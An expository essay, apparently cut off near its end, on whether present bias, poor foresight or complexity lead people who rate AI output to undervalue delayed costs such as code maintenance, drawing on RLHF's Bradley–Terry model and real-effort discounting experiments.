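# Present bias and hyperbolic discounting in people who rate AI work

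## How ratings train AI systems, and how people weigh later outcomes

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now compared with everything later. Hyperbolic discounting is a related pattern in which an outcome loses much of its value over the first days or weeks of delay and much less over later periods of the same length. Economists and psychologists have studied both mainly in people choosing between sums of money. Both may matter for AI because developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of their output, and people usually give those judgments as soon as the output arrives.

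A rater is anyone whose judgment of an AI output is recorded, whether a hired annotator, an ordinary user or an expert reviewer. Suppose a rater compares two pieces of AI-written code, one of which does more today but will be harder to maintain. At delivery, the rater can only forecast the extra maintenance. If raters give it too little weight, their ratings will favour outputs whose problems appear late. Whether raters do this, and why, is disputed. They may prefer benefits that come soon, or they may not foresee the maintenance. Present bias may also barely affect them, since many raters judge on somebody else's behalf. Direct measurements of discounting in AI raters appear to be scarce, so much of the evidence comes from software developers and general laboratory subjects.

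### From a comparison to a trained system

The best-known way of training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect preference data, which are records of which of two outputs raters preferred, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. In the last step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the system from drifting too far from its starting point. (Its strength often carries the symbol β, which has nothing to do with the β of present bias.)

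A rater typically sees two answers to one prompt and marks a preference on a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the researchers still reduced each rating to a binary signal before training the reward model. Consumer products also collect thumbs up or down, and sometimes ask users to choose between two answers. Raters can express a view about later outcomes, such as maintenance work in two months' time, only through that single mark.

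To turn such marks into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Each output has a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the whole data set. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang and colleagues at Nvidia used a scaled version of this loss. They took an existing language model with 70 billion parameters and added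 a layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but many of them still use the Bradley–Terry formula.

The formula is convenient, but people do not always behave as it requires. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) list the main failures in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) when a different quality decides each comparison. Raters also differ, and pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the mixture of raters that produced them.

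The formula does not include dates, so a drawback that appears eight weeks later affects the score only if it affected the rater's choice. Developers could in principle wait and ask again, but they have two reasons to ask immediately. In a conversation of several turns, the exchange normally continues from the answer the rater picked, so the rater has to choose before it can go on. Developers also want comparisons between outputs of the model they are currently training, or a closely related one, because Lambert and others regard such data as the most useful. If they waited two months, the ratings would be for an older model.

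Developers train current AI systems using human ratings, judgments by other AI models, and rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows the ratio of human to AI preference data used to train their latest systems, though Lambert reports that these laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

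### Two deliveries

In an invented example, delivery A saves 10 hours of work now but adds 6 hours of work in eight weeks, while delivery B saves 6 hours now and adds no work later. If later hours count as much as present ones, B is better, with a net saving of 6 hours compared with 4 for A.

Let w be the share of the later loss that a rater counts. The rater then values A at 10 − 6w and B at 6. A rater who counts the whole loss (w = 1) values A at 4 and prefers B, but one who discounts the loss by more than a third (w < 2/3) prefers A.

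The Bradley–Terry formula replaces this sharp threshold with a probability of choosing A. If one hour is worth one point of score (an arbitrary scale), a rater who counts the lost time in full (w = 1) picks A about 12% of the time. This rises to 50% at w = 2/3, 73% at w = 1/2 and 98% at w = 0. The example also shows why ratings from a mixed group are hard to interpret. A group in which everyone counts half of the lost time would choose A 73% of the time, and so would a group in which about 70% of raters ignore the lost time and the rest count all of it.

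Who gains the 10 hours and who loses the 6 depends on the rater. A user who asked for code for her own project gains the 10 hours now and loses the 6 in eight weeks, if she is still working on it. She resembles a subject in a discounting experiment more closely than other raters do. A user at a company may have moved to another project by then, leaving a colleague to do the repair.

A hired annotator earns a wage for making the comparison, and neither saves the 10 hours nor spends the 6. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data sets for the most popular language models. He describes a typical contract in which the supplier delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. On that schedule, the 6 hours in the example would come after the last batch had gone out. Annotators work from detailed instructions, which could require them to count maintenance, but Lambert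 says it is an open question whether they follow such instructions or their own values.

Expert reviewers, such as senior engineers whom a developer pays to judge code, are in the same position as annotators with respect to the hours. But many of them have spent years repairing other people's shortcuts and can estimate how much work a shortcut will cause later. An expert who maintains the system she reviews code for is a special case, because she will spend the 6 hours herself even if someone else benefits from the 10.

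### Three discount functions

Economists describe the effect of delay with a discount function, D(t), the share of its value that an outcome keeps when it lies t periods ahead. Paul Samuelson proposed the standard version in 1937, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, recount in their review of the field. It is exponential:

D(t) = δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1.

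Every further period of delay removes the same proportion of value, whether it is tomorrow or a day next year. Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way, but the formula was simple and resembled compound interest, and economists took it up quickly. The hyperbolic function has the form

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means steeper discounting. Here the proportion lost per period is large at first and then shrinks. The quasi-hyperbolic function is an approximation that is easier to work with:

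D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for every later period.

The factor β applies once to every outcome that is not immediate, and when β = 1, discounting is exponential. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this form in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and David Laibson's work in the 1990s made it the usual model of present bias in individuals. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014), in *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe β as stretching the distance between now and the next period. If β equals δ, a delay from today to tomorrow reduces an outcome's value by the same proportion as a two-day delay starting tomorrow.

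The functions give different results for a pair of choices that Frederick and colleagues use as an illustration. Someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The table gives the present value of each sum, with parameters chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Discount function | $100 now | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
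| Exponential, δ = 0.9 per day | 100 | 99 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 per day | 100 | 91.67 | 14.29 | 15.28 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 1 | 100 | 77 | 70 | 77 |

An exponential discounter takes the $100 both times. Changing δ could not make the two choices differ, because the value of the larger sum divided by that of the smaller is 1.1δ however far away the payments are. Under the other two functions, the person takes the $100 when it is available today but chooses the larger sum when the choice is about next month.

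Researchers have observed such reversals in general laboratory subjects and in pigeons. In the human experiments that Frederick and colleagues cite, however, people answered both questions in one sitting, so the results do not show directly that someone who chooses the $110 today would switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day came. The other common finding, that people apply lower discount rates to longer delays, also has a rival explanation. Daniel Read asked people about a 24-month interval and, separately, about the three 8-month intervals that make it up. They discounted more in total over the three shorter intervals, and the rate hardly differed between the early and late ones. Steep discounting over short delays might therefore come partly from how finely a question divides time.

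All three functions allow a rater to prefer delivery A, but they differ in how steeply the rater must discount. An exponential discounter needs a weekly δ below about 0.95. Someone who consistently discounted at that rate would give an outcome one year away only about 7% of the weight of an immediate one, and few people who save for retirement can discount that steeply. A hyperbolic discounter needs a k above 1/16 per week. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with δ = 1 needs only a β below two thirds, and can be perfectly patient about trade-offs entirely in the future.

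That last possibility also produces a reversal in the example. Take a user with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. At delivery she values A at 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 hours and B at 6, so she picks A. If someone had asked her a month earlier which kind of delivery she wanted, β would have applied to every hour in both options, so she would have valued A at 2.4 hours and B at 3.6 and asked for B.

The result depends on the 10 hours counting as immediate. Ericson and Laibson (2018) stress in *Intertemporal Choice* that the model concerns pleasures and pains at the moment people feel them, and they list "How soon is 'now'?" among the field's open questions. The user usually saves those hours over the following days. If "now" lasts only an hour or so, then both the benefit and the drawback of A are in the future at the moment of rating, β discounts them equally, and the user goes back to preferring B. Only the satisfaction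 of seeing the thing work is still immediate.

### Time discounting and time preference

People can give a later outcome a weight below 1 for reasons other than a preference for the present. Frederick and colleagues distinguish time discounting from time preference, which a single discount rate combines. Time discounting covers "any reason for caring less about a future consequence", including doubt that it will happen and the expectation that one's tastes will change. Time preference covers only the preference for having a benefit sooner when nothing else differs.

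We need this distinction to judge whether a rater who picks A has made a mistake. Imagine a rater who has no time preference but believes the repair work has only a 60% chance of being needed, perhaps because many projects end within eight weeks. This rater also sets w at 0.6 and picks A. If the 60% is accurate, the choice is correct, since the expected cost is 3.6 hours and A is worth 6.4. If the cost is certain, as it is in the example, the same choice rests on a bad forecast. A rater who knows the cost is certain and discounts it anyway is showing time preference. We can't tell these cases apart from one recorded choice of A.

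Experiments outside AI rating suggest that doubt about receiving later rewards explains much of the preference for immediate ones. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group of people 100 Dutch florins immediately or 110 florins in a month, and 82% took the smaller sum. When another group chose between a 50% chance of the immediate sum and a 50% chance of the later one, only 39% chose the immediate option. Impatience alone should have affected both groups equally, so part of the attraction of immediate money seems to be its certainty.

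Experimenters have trouble removing such doubts. Uri Benzion and colleagues asked respondents to imagine arriving to collect their earnings and learning that a "financially solid" public institute was "temporarily short of funds". Respondents then named the later payment that would make up for waiting. Some of what they asked for was surely compensation for the risk of never being paid, and some may have covered rising prices, since they had lived through three-digit inflation.

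A person's choices can fit a hyperbolic discount curve even if they have no self-control problem. Ericson and Laibson describe a perfectly patient person who thinks that a promised reward may fall through, at a constant but unknown rate. The longer the promise survives, the more likely it is that the rate is low, so each further week of waiting adds less risk than the one before. That person's choices therefore show the same declining discount rate as a hyperbolic discounter's.

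Samuelson's formula uses one number to represent motives that earlier economists treated separately. John Rae, writing in 1834, emphasized the passion that an available pleasure arouses. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in 1889 that people imagine their future wants incompletely and never think of some of them at all.

For a rater, w is roughly the product of four factors: the probability the rater gives to the later harm, the share of its size that the rater foresees, the share left after discounting for delay alone, and, if the harm falls on someone else, the share of it that the rater takes into account. If each factor is 0.9, w is about 0.66, and the rater picks A.

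## The case that raters prefer immediate benefits

Many people put off exercise or a tax return because the effort comes now and the benefit comes later. The same habit may lead raters to discount repairs that are weeks away when they have a working result today. A rater could then know exactly how much extra work a piece of code will cause and still rate it too highly because that work comes later.

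The evidence for this view comes from experiments in which economists paid for tedious tasks done by laboratory subjects and by online workers who take small paid jobs. Participants chose less work for today than for a later date. None of them rated AI output, so applying the results to raters is an inference.

### Origins of the theory

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that people who make the best possible plan today will generally not follow it later, even if everything turns out as they expected. Suppose someone decides in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958. When 1957 becomes the present, she may want to spend more of the money immediately than she had planned.

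Strotz wrote the weight on an outcome as λ(t − τ), where t is the date of the outcome and τ is today's date. The 1956 plan remains optimal only if the weight on 1958 relative to 1957 stays the same as τ moves forward. Strotz showed that this happens for every plan only when λ(t) = k^t, the exponential function that Samuelson had proposed. He thought the idea that people discount this way needed a justification, and he offered one. People who discount differently and fail to notice become what he called spendthrifts. Those who do notice can bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did, or choose a more modest plan that they will keep.

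The psychologist and psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed a theory of impulsiveness, which earlier writers had blamed on improvidence, a weak will or a poor imagination. In *Specious Reward* (1975), he pointed out that the curve Strotz drew falls steeply over short delays and then flattens. He also stressed Strotz's observation that people's preferences change over time even when they have learned nothing new. This matters for raters because someone who had only made a bad forecast would have no reason to change her mind until she learned something.

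Strotz's article inspired David Laibson's work on self-control, according to Harvard Magazine's *Purse Strings of the Heart*. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) analysed consumers who expect to be tempted and therefore want to limit their own later choices. They can do so by holding assets that take time to sell, such as houses and savings bonds, which Laibson compared to the goose that laid golden eggs.

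In 1999 Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguished "sophisticated" people, who know about their own present bias, from "naive" people, who do not. Economists now write β̂ for the β a person believes she has. A fully sophisticated person has β̂ = β, and a fully naive one has β̂ = 1. Someone with a β of 0.8 and a β̂ of 0.9 foresees half of her bias.

### Experiments with tedious work

Money is a poor test of present bias because people can save or borrow outside the laboratory, so they need not spend $100 on the day they receive it. Effort is a better test because people feel it as they work and cannot store or trade it.

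In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) compared the choices that the same people made over time about money and about effort. According to the version they circulated in 2013, they recruited 102 people from a subject pool at Berkeley for seven weeks. The subjects transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows of Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. In week 1 they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2 they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers, but now some of the work was due that day. The exchange rate varied, so putting off one task added between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks to the following week. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so pay gave nobody a reason to prefer one date to the other.

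The 80 subjects in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they chose a week ahead, but 24.1, about 9% fewer, when they chose on the day. The estimated β was 0.89 for effort and between 0.97 and 0.99 for cash, which the experimenters handed over in the laboratory. These subjects had agreed to work for seven weeks before receiving most of their pay, so they may have been more patient than average.

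Some of them may have cut the day's work because they turned out to be busy. To separate this from present bias, the experimenters let subjects choose in week 4 to give their next advance decision a 90% chance of counting instead of 10%. When this commitment was free, 59% took it. In earlier weeks, they had cut the present day's work by an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 among the rest. Someone who merely expects surprises should prefer to stay flexible, so the link between cutting work and choosing commitment supports present bias. Yet 91% turned the commitment down when it cost 25 cents. Either they saw little need for it or the stakes were too small for them to care.

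In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 participants over seven weeks how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.83. They also chose 4–12% fewer tasks when they answered just after working than just before. Augenblick and Rabin attribute this to projection bias, people's tendency to assume they will feel later as they do now.

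In that experiment all the pay came after the work, so the estimate depends on assuming that people are equally present-biased about money and effort. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, did not make this assumption. They recruited people through the online research platform Prolific for three consecutive days of transcription, and paid everyone on the third day. Someone deciding on day 1 how much to do that day faced immediate effort and delayed pay. On day 3, both were immediate. By comparing such decisions, the researchers could estimate β separately for effort and money.

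Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later day. Their β for effort was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the statistical model, while the average β for money did not differ significantly from 1. If hired annotators are similar, any present bias they have applies more to the effort of rating than to when they are paid.

Cerrone and colleagues analysed only 80 of the 138 people who began the study. Some had dropped out, and the researchers removed those who most often gave inconsistent answers. They counted choosing less work for a later day as inconsistent. That choice is the opposite of present bias, so the exclusions may have made the average bias look larger.

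Other causes, such as optimism, may also contribute to results like these. In another real-effort experiment, Matthew Gibson and co-authors used information about people's past choices to distinguish present bias from optimism. The participants' responses were compatible with optimism and ruled out present bias as the only reason for their inconsistency. Someone who always expects to have more free time next week will also plan more work than she does. She needs to predict her free time more accurately rather than become more patient.

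### People notice the bias in others

Augenblick and Rabin also asked participants to predict their later choices. The published estimates imply that participants understood at most 24% of their present bias. Another version of the abstract, on Rabin's website, gives 9–18%. A person with a β of 0.83 who understood 24% of the bias would believe her β was 0.96.

Cerrone and colleagues found that people were more aware of their present bias. Their participants predicted that they would choose 10% fewer tasks for the same day and actually chose 14% fewer. The estimated β̂ was between 0.80 and 0.88. On these figures, participants foresaw roughly 60% of their bias, and about three quarters of them correctly predicted its direction. The researchers suggest that prediction was easier in their experiment because the sessions were a day apart instead of a week. People may therefore be fairly realistic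 about how they will choose tomorrow but quite naive about how they will choose in eight weeks.

People also seem to judge others' present bias more accurately than their own. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, surveyed 57 students on the first day of an accounting course. Each had to choose a company to analyse and email the choice to the instructor by a deadline in April. On average, the students expected to do this 22 days early and expected their classmates to do it 9 days early. They actually did it 7 days early on average. The published version reports an online experiment with real work, in which participants had an average β of 0.82. They believed that other people's β was 0.87 and that their own was 1.03, so they expected no present bias in themselves. The gap between the two beliefs tended to be larger for participants who were especially optimistic about their own free time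 and enjoyment of the task compared with other people's.

If raters notice present bias in others but not in themselves, they will rarely correct for it unprompted. A senior engineer may suspect that a junior colleague likes a piece of code because it works today, but never suspect herself of the same bias. No experiment has tested this with people rating AI output.

### When the immediate outcome is certain

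A program that already runs offers an immediate and certain benefit, while the work of maintaining it is usually delayed and uncertain. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, tested whether certainty makes present bias stronger. Experimenters usually ask for many decisions and carry out one at random, so subjects know that any single answer probably won't matter, but Reddinger made some answers certain to be carried out.

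The subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs such as tagging photographs, who had each completed at least 1,000 jobs. They resemble hired annotators more than the other subjects in these experiments do, although they chose how much tedious work to do and didn't judge anyone's output. Their task was to count the zeros in strings of sixteen binary digits. On a Monday they divided 360 of these tasks between the next two Wednesdays, and on the first Wednesday they decided again. β was 0.895 when each decision had a 10% chance of counting, and 0.281 when they knew on the Wednesday that their decision would count.

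The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment (2024), Reddinger reported estimates of 1.009 and 0.581. The 0.281 estimate has a standard error of 0.19, so the data are compatible with values from about zero to 0.65. Certainty that a decision will count may not be the cause. In another group, each decision had a 50% chance of counting, and β was 0.336, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.281. It may be enough for people to think their choice is likely to matter.

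### Two routes into a rating

Present bias could affect ratings in two ways. A user may overvalue having a working result now, and raters of every kind may skip the immediate effort of checking it.

The table shows how much the overvaluing could matter in the earlier example, where delivery A saves 10 hours now but requires 6 hours of work in eight weeks, while B saves 6 hours and adds no later work. It assumes that the user receives the savings immediately, does the later work herself, and discounts that work only through present bias, so that w equals β. Each row uses the β from one experiment, and one hour is again worth one point in the Bradley–Terry formula.

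| Source of β | β for effort | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1 | 12% |
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.89 | 21% |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 | 27% |
| Fedyk, published version | 0.82 | 28% |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.70–0.79 | 32–45% |
| Reddinger, 10% chance of counting | 0.895 | 20% |
| Reddinger, certain to count | 0.281 | 91% |

Except in Reddinger's certain condition, users still choose B most of the time. Present bias of the usual size therefore narrows B's lead without reversing it, and a reward model trained on such choices would still score B higher. The preference can reverse when the two options are closer in value. If A added 4.5 hours of later work instead of 6, B would still save more time overall (6 hours against 5.5), but a user with a β of 0.83 would value A at about 6.3 hours and prefer it.

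The table also treats all 10 hours as immediate, which favors the view that raters prefer immediate benefits. In a 2018 study that Reddinger cites, Augenblick used similar tasks and found that present bias largely fades within three days, so hours that a user saves next week would probably not count as immediate. A hired annotator saves no hours, which is the basis for the objection that present bias hardly applies to people who rate for others.

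Skipping a check is closer to what the laboratory subjects did. Reading unfamiliar code line by line is tedious, and the benefit of finding a defect usually comes later. Suppose a check takes a user one hour and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a defect that would otherwise take up six hours of her time two months later. The expected saving is 1.2 hours, so if she planned her week in advance, she would include the check. When the time comes, she values the saving at 1.2β hours and skips the check if β is below 0.833. Someone with Augenblick and Rabin's average β of 0.83 falls just below that threshold and would skip it.

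A 17% discount on the benefit of checking code (β = 0.83) can lead a user to skip the check. If she hasn't looked for a defect, her rating can reflect it only through a general guess about how often such code goes wrong. The rating can then omit almost all of the defect's later harm, rather than just 17% of it.

Naivety makes the problem worse when the check can wait. A user may give the code a thumbs up today and intend to review it tomorrow. With a β of 0.83, an hour of checking tomorrow feels like 50 minutes today, so postponing is attractive unless a day's delay adds more than about 12 minutes of work. If she is naive, she believes she will do it tomorrow, and she may repeat the same reasoning every day until the release. A sophisticated user would foresee this and might check at once, but even then the system would already have recorded her thumbs up.

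Annotators usually have to submit one comparison before they start the next, so they can skip a check but cannot postpone it. Skipping it does not by itself show present bias. An annotator who earns a fixed sum per comparison, and whose supervisor never examines the work, gains nothing from an extra hour of checking, however patient she is. Present bias adds to the problem only if careful work brings her a later benefit, such as a renewed contract. One could test for it by asking annotators on Monday how many of Friday's comparisons they want to check thoroughly, then asking again on Friday. If they are present-biased, they should choose a lower number on Friday. Tiredness might lower it further, since Augenblick and Rabin's participants wanted less work when they had just finished some.

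### When raters know the later cost

An experimenter can test whether raters prefer immediate benefits or only fail to foresee later work by telling them about that work. Suppose users are told that delivery A will certainly take them 6 hours to repair in eight weeks. Users who had only failed to foresee the repair should now count all 6 hours, while users who prefer immediate benefits should still discount them.

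The laboratory experiments partly meet this condition. Augenblick and colleagues required subjects to do ten tasks of each kind before every decision, so the subjects knew how tedious the work was. They also knew exactly how much of it they were assigning to each week, and they still postponed some of it. But they could not know how busy they would be a week later, so the optimism that Gibson and co-authors found could still have affected their choices.

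Users who are told about the repairs would also have no need to check for that problem. The experiment would measure only how much they overvalue a working result, and would miss any bias that enters ratings because users skip checks. If users still discounted the repairs after being told about them, that would not prove present bias. They might doubt the experimenter or expect a colleague to do the repairs, and some economists argue that people undervalue delayed outcomes because they find them complicated to evaluate.

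Asking users a month before delivery would help to separate these explanations. Present-biased users should then give the repairs almost full weight relative to the savings, while users who expect someone else to do the repairs should discount them as much as before.

The experimenter could also compare repairs due in two weeks with repairs due in eight. Under the quasi-hyperbolic function, with δ close to 1, raters should discount both by about the same proportion. Ainslie has urged a return to the pure hyperbolic function, under which raters should discount the repairs due in eight weeks more.

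## The case that raters fail to foresee later costs

A user who spends six hours in week eight repairing a piece of code may say, perhaps rightly, that she would have chosen differently if she had known. She may care about her future hours as much as her present ones, but at delivery she could see that the program ran, not that it would need repair.

This explanation applies to more raters than impatience does. A hired annotator gains none of the 10 hours that delivery A saves, so she has little to be impatient about, but she is just as likely as a user to fail to foresee the later repair. The evidence again comes from general laboratory subjects and online workers who chose between payments or divided up tedious tasks, and none of them rated AI output.

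### A patient person who looks impatient

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, showed mathematically that a perfectly patient person with imperfect foresight can behave like a hyperbolic discounter. In their model, she has to estimate the value u of a later event. She imagines the event and gets a signal s = u + ε, where the error ε is zero on average. She also knows that events of this kind have an average value μ and a variance σ_u² around it. Bayes' rule then gives her best estimate:

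estimate = μ + D(s − μ), where D = 1/(1 + σ_ε²/σ_u²).

If she imagines the event perfectly, the error variance σ_ε² is zero, D is 1 and she trusts her signal completely. The larger the error variance, the closer her estimate moves to the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Gabaix and Laibson assume that distant events are harder to imagine. If the error variance grows in proportion to the delay t, then

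D(t) = 1/(1 + αt),

where α is the error variance added per period, divided by σ_u². This is the hyperbolic discount function, with α in place of k.

Their example is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Steering around it would cost her 2 units, and hitting it would cost 4. Most potholes are small, with an average cost of 1, and this one is hard to make out, so the variance of the error in her estimate is nine times the variance in cost among potholes. D is therefore 0.1. On average, such drivers estimate the damage at 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3, which is less than the cost of steering, so they drive straight on. They care about the damage, and their decision is reasonable given what they can see.

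The same arithmetic applies to deliveries A and B, where only A needs 6 hours of repair in week eight. For a patient user who shrinks her estimates towards zero, D replaces w. The table shows the average result for three invented values of α, again counting one hour as one point in the Bradley–Terry formula.

| α per week | D at 2 weeks | D at 8 weeks | Value of A (B = 6) | Chance of choosing A |
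|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 5.2 | 31% |
| 1/16 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 6 | 50% |
| 1/8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 7 | 73% |

Shrinking towards a different average would not change the comparison. Suppose the user in the last row believes that deliveries add 2 hours of later work on average. She estimates 4 hours for A and 1 hour for B, so she values A at 6 hours and B at 5. A still leads by one hour because she has moved both estimates towards the same number.

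Collecting more ratings would not remove the shrinkage. Averaging over many raters cancels out their individual errors, but every rater has also moved her estimate towards the average. Gabaix and Laibson prove a related result about an imaginary "confused social scientist" who observes such people's choices and assumes they discount the future. The scientist recovers D(t) as their discount function, although they do not discount at all. A developer who studied only the ratings could make the same mistake.

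### Costs that never come to mind

In a second version of the model, the future has N separate components, and a person thinks of only n of them. Her estimates then give the truth a weight of D = n/N. The six hours of repair might be an hour each of rereading the code, updating a library, fixing a broken test, moving some data, rewriting the instructions and explaining the change to a colleague. A user who thinks of three of these counts three hours, so her w is one half.

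On this version, raters should also discount the later costs of complicated outputs more than those of simple ones. Suppose that imagining one component of a repair takes one unit of mental effort for each week ahead, and that a rater has 24 units available. She can think of all six components of a repair due within four weeks, but only three if it is due in eight. If the repair due in eight weeks had twelve components, she would still think of only three, and w would fall from a half to a quarter.

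If next week is as hard to imagine as next year, people see the present clearly but foresee all later outcomes equally badly. The model then produces the quasi-hyperbolic function with δ = 1 and β = n/N. A β below 1 can therefore reflect poor foresight as well as a desire for immediate results.

### Telling poor foresight from impatience

A user's change of mind does not show which explanation is right. Suppose a patient user has an α of 0.07 per week. At delivery, she values A at about 6.15 hours and B at 6, so she picks A. Four weeks earlier, she would have found both the savings and the repair harder to imagine, and would have valued A at 4.55 hours and B at 4.69. She would have asked for B and then picked A, as a present-biased user might.

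But she would not pay to restrict her later choices, because she expects to know more by then. Most people in real-effort experiments refuse to pay for commitment, which fits this account, but people who do not recognise their own present bias would also refuse.

Gabaix and Laibson expect people to discount less in areas they know well, when they have longer to think, and when the stakes are high, because foresight should improve with experience and thought. They cite an experiment in which Blanchard and Hayden gave monkeys an abstract choice between sooner and later rewards on a computer. The monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second, but they showed very little discounting when a task with the same timing resembled foraging. If raters are similar, a senior engineer should discount future maintenance work less than a novice does, even if the two are equally patient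 with their own money.

In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) tested how time to think affects people's choices about when to work. They recruited 122 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who divided tedious tasks between two one-hour work periods. Postponing tasks usually increased the total amount of work. Workers put every task in the first period in 46% of choices when they chose right after reading about the options, and in 73% when they had to wait an hour before choosing.

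Present bias does not easily explain the difference, because both groups chose between working immediately and working later. A third group chose between two future work periods, without waiting first. If workers had been reacting only to immediate effort, putting both periods in the future should have helped as much as the hour's wait, but it had only 40% of the effect. A laboratory version gave similar results, and participants who had waited did no better on unrelated reasoning questions. The hour seems to have helped them think about this particular choice rather than making them more careful in general.

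These workers decided about the next few hours, and they already knew what the tasks involved. An extra hour might help an annotator less if she doesn't know what maintaining the code will require. Still, annotators who work through comparisons quickly are more like the workers who chose at once.

### Discounting without any delay

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) suspected instead that people find it hard to combine an amount with a delay, even when they know both exactly.

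According to the manuscript they circulated in 2024, the researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific. Participants said how much money paid earlier would be worth the same to them as delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months. They also answered matching questions that involved no waiting, such as how much they would accept in place of $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4%. The researchers call these questions atemporal mirrors. They have a correct answer, which in this example is $30.64, and anyone who gives a different value loses money.

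Participants made the same pattern of errors in the mirrors as in the questions about real delays. They undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. As a result, their apparent impatience fell as the number of steps grew, and the decline was 86% as strong as with real delays. People also tended to choose similarly in both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.34.

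In another experiment, 645 people also said how certain they were of their answers. They expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions, and when they saw a question twice, they changed their answer 60% of the time. Impatience declined a tenth as much in decisions without doubt or inconsistency as in the others. The pattern grew stronger when the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems and gave people 25 seconds to answer. Most of the delayed payments were hypothetical, but a version with real food-delivery vouchers gave similar results.

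These errors affect some ways of measuring present bias more than others. Economists often estimate β from the shape of the discount curve, which they plot from how people value payments at many different delays. When Enke and colleagues applied this method to the mirrors, they got a β of 0.85, even though the mirrors involved no waiting.

A better method is to offer people the same pair of payments twice, with both dates pushed back equally the second time. The interval between the payments stays the same, so any difficulty with long intervals should affect both answers equally. Pushing both dates back by four to six months lowered people's implied annual discount rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, whereas the equivalent change in the mirrors raised it. Some present bias therefore seems to be real, but much less than the shape of the curve suggests.

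The participants knew the amounts and dates, so they had nothing to foresee. This limits how far the experiment supports the view that raters would count later costs if they could see them. A rater who knows that an output will need six hours of repair still has to weigh that time against everything else she has noticed about the two outputs. If she errs because that comparison is too hard, more information about the repair could make it harder.

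Researchers also dispute what mirror tasks show. Ryan Oprea had used them to argue that many well-known attitudes to risk are mistakes. In a comment on that work, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) attributed the result to the 75% of subjects who had made errors on comprehension questions. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the pattern remains among the other 25% when measured by the average response instead of the median.

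Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues then tested both mirror tasks and self-reported doubt on more than 4,000 people in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026). They found little match between risky and risk-free choices once subjects understood that the mirrors involved no risk. They also found that people often report low confidence because they are nearly indifferent or unsure how a gamble will turn out, rather than because they think they chose badly. Their data concern risk, not delay, but they name the study by Enke and colleagues as an example of inferring mistakes from low confidence. That study's figure of one tenth may therefore overstate how much of the pattern comes from error.

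### Evidence from real effort

Much of this criticism does not seem to apply to the real-effort experiments. When Augenblick and his co-authors asked people to divide their work a second time, the interval between the two dates had not changed. Difficulty with combining amounts and delays should have affected both decisions, so it does not explain why people chose less work when the first date arrived. Enke and colleagues endorse this kind of comparison for money, though they suggest that complexity may also distort choices about effort.

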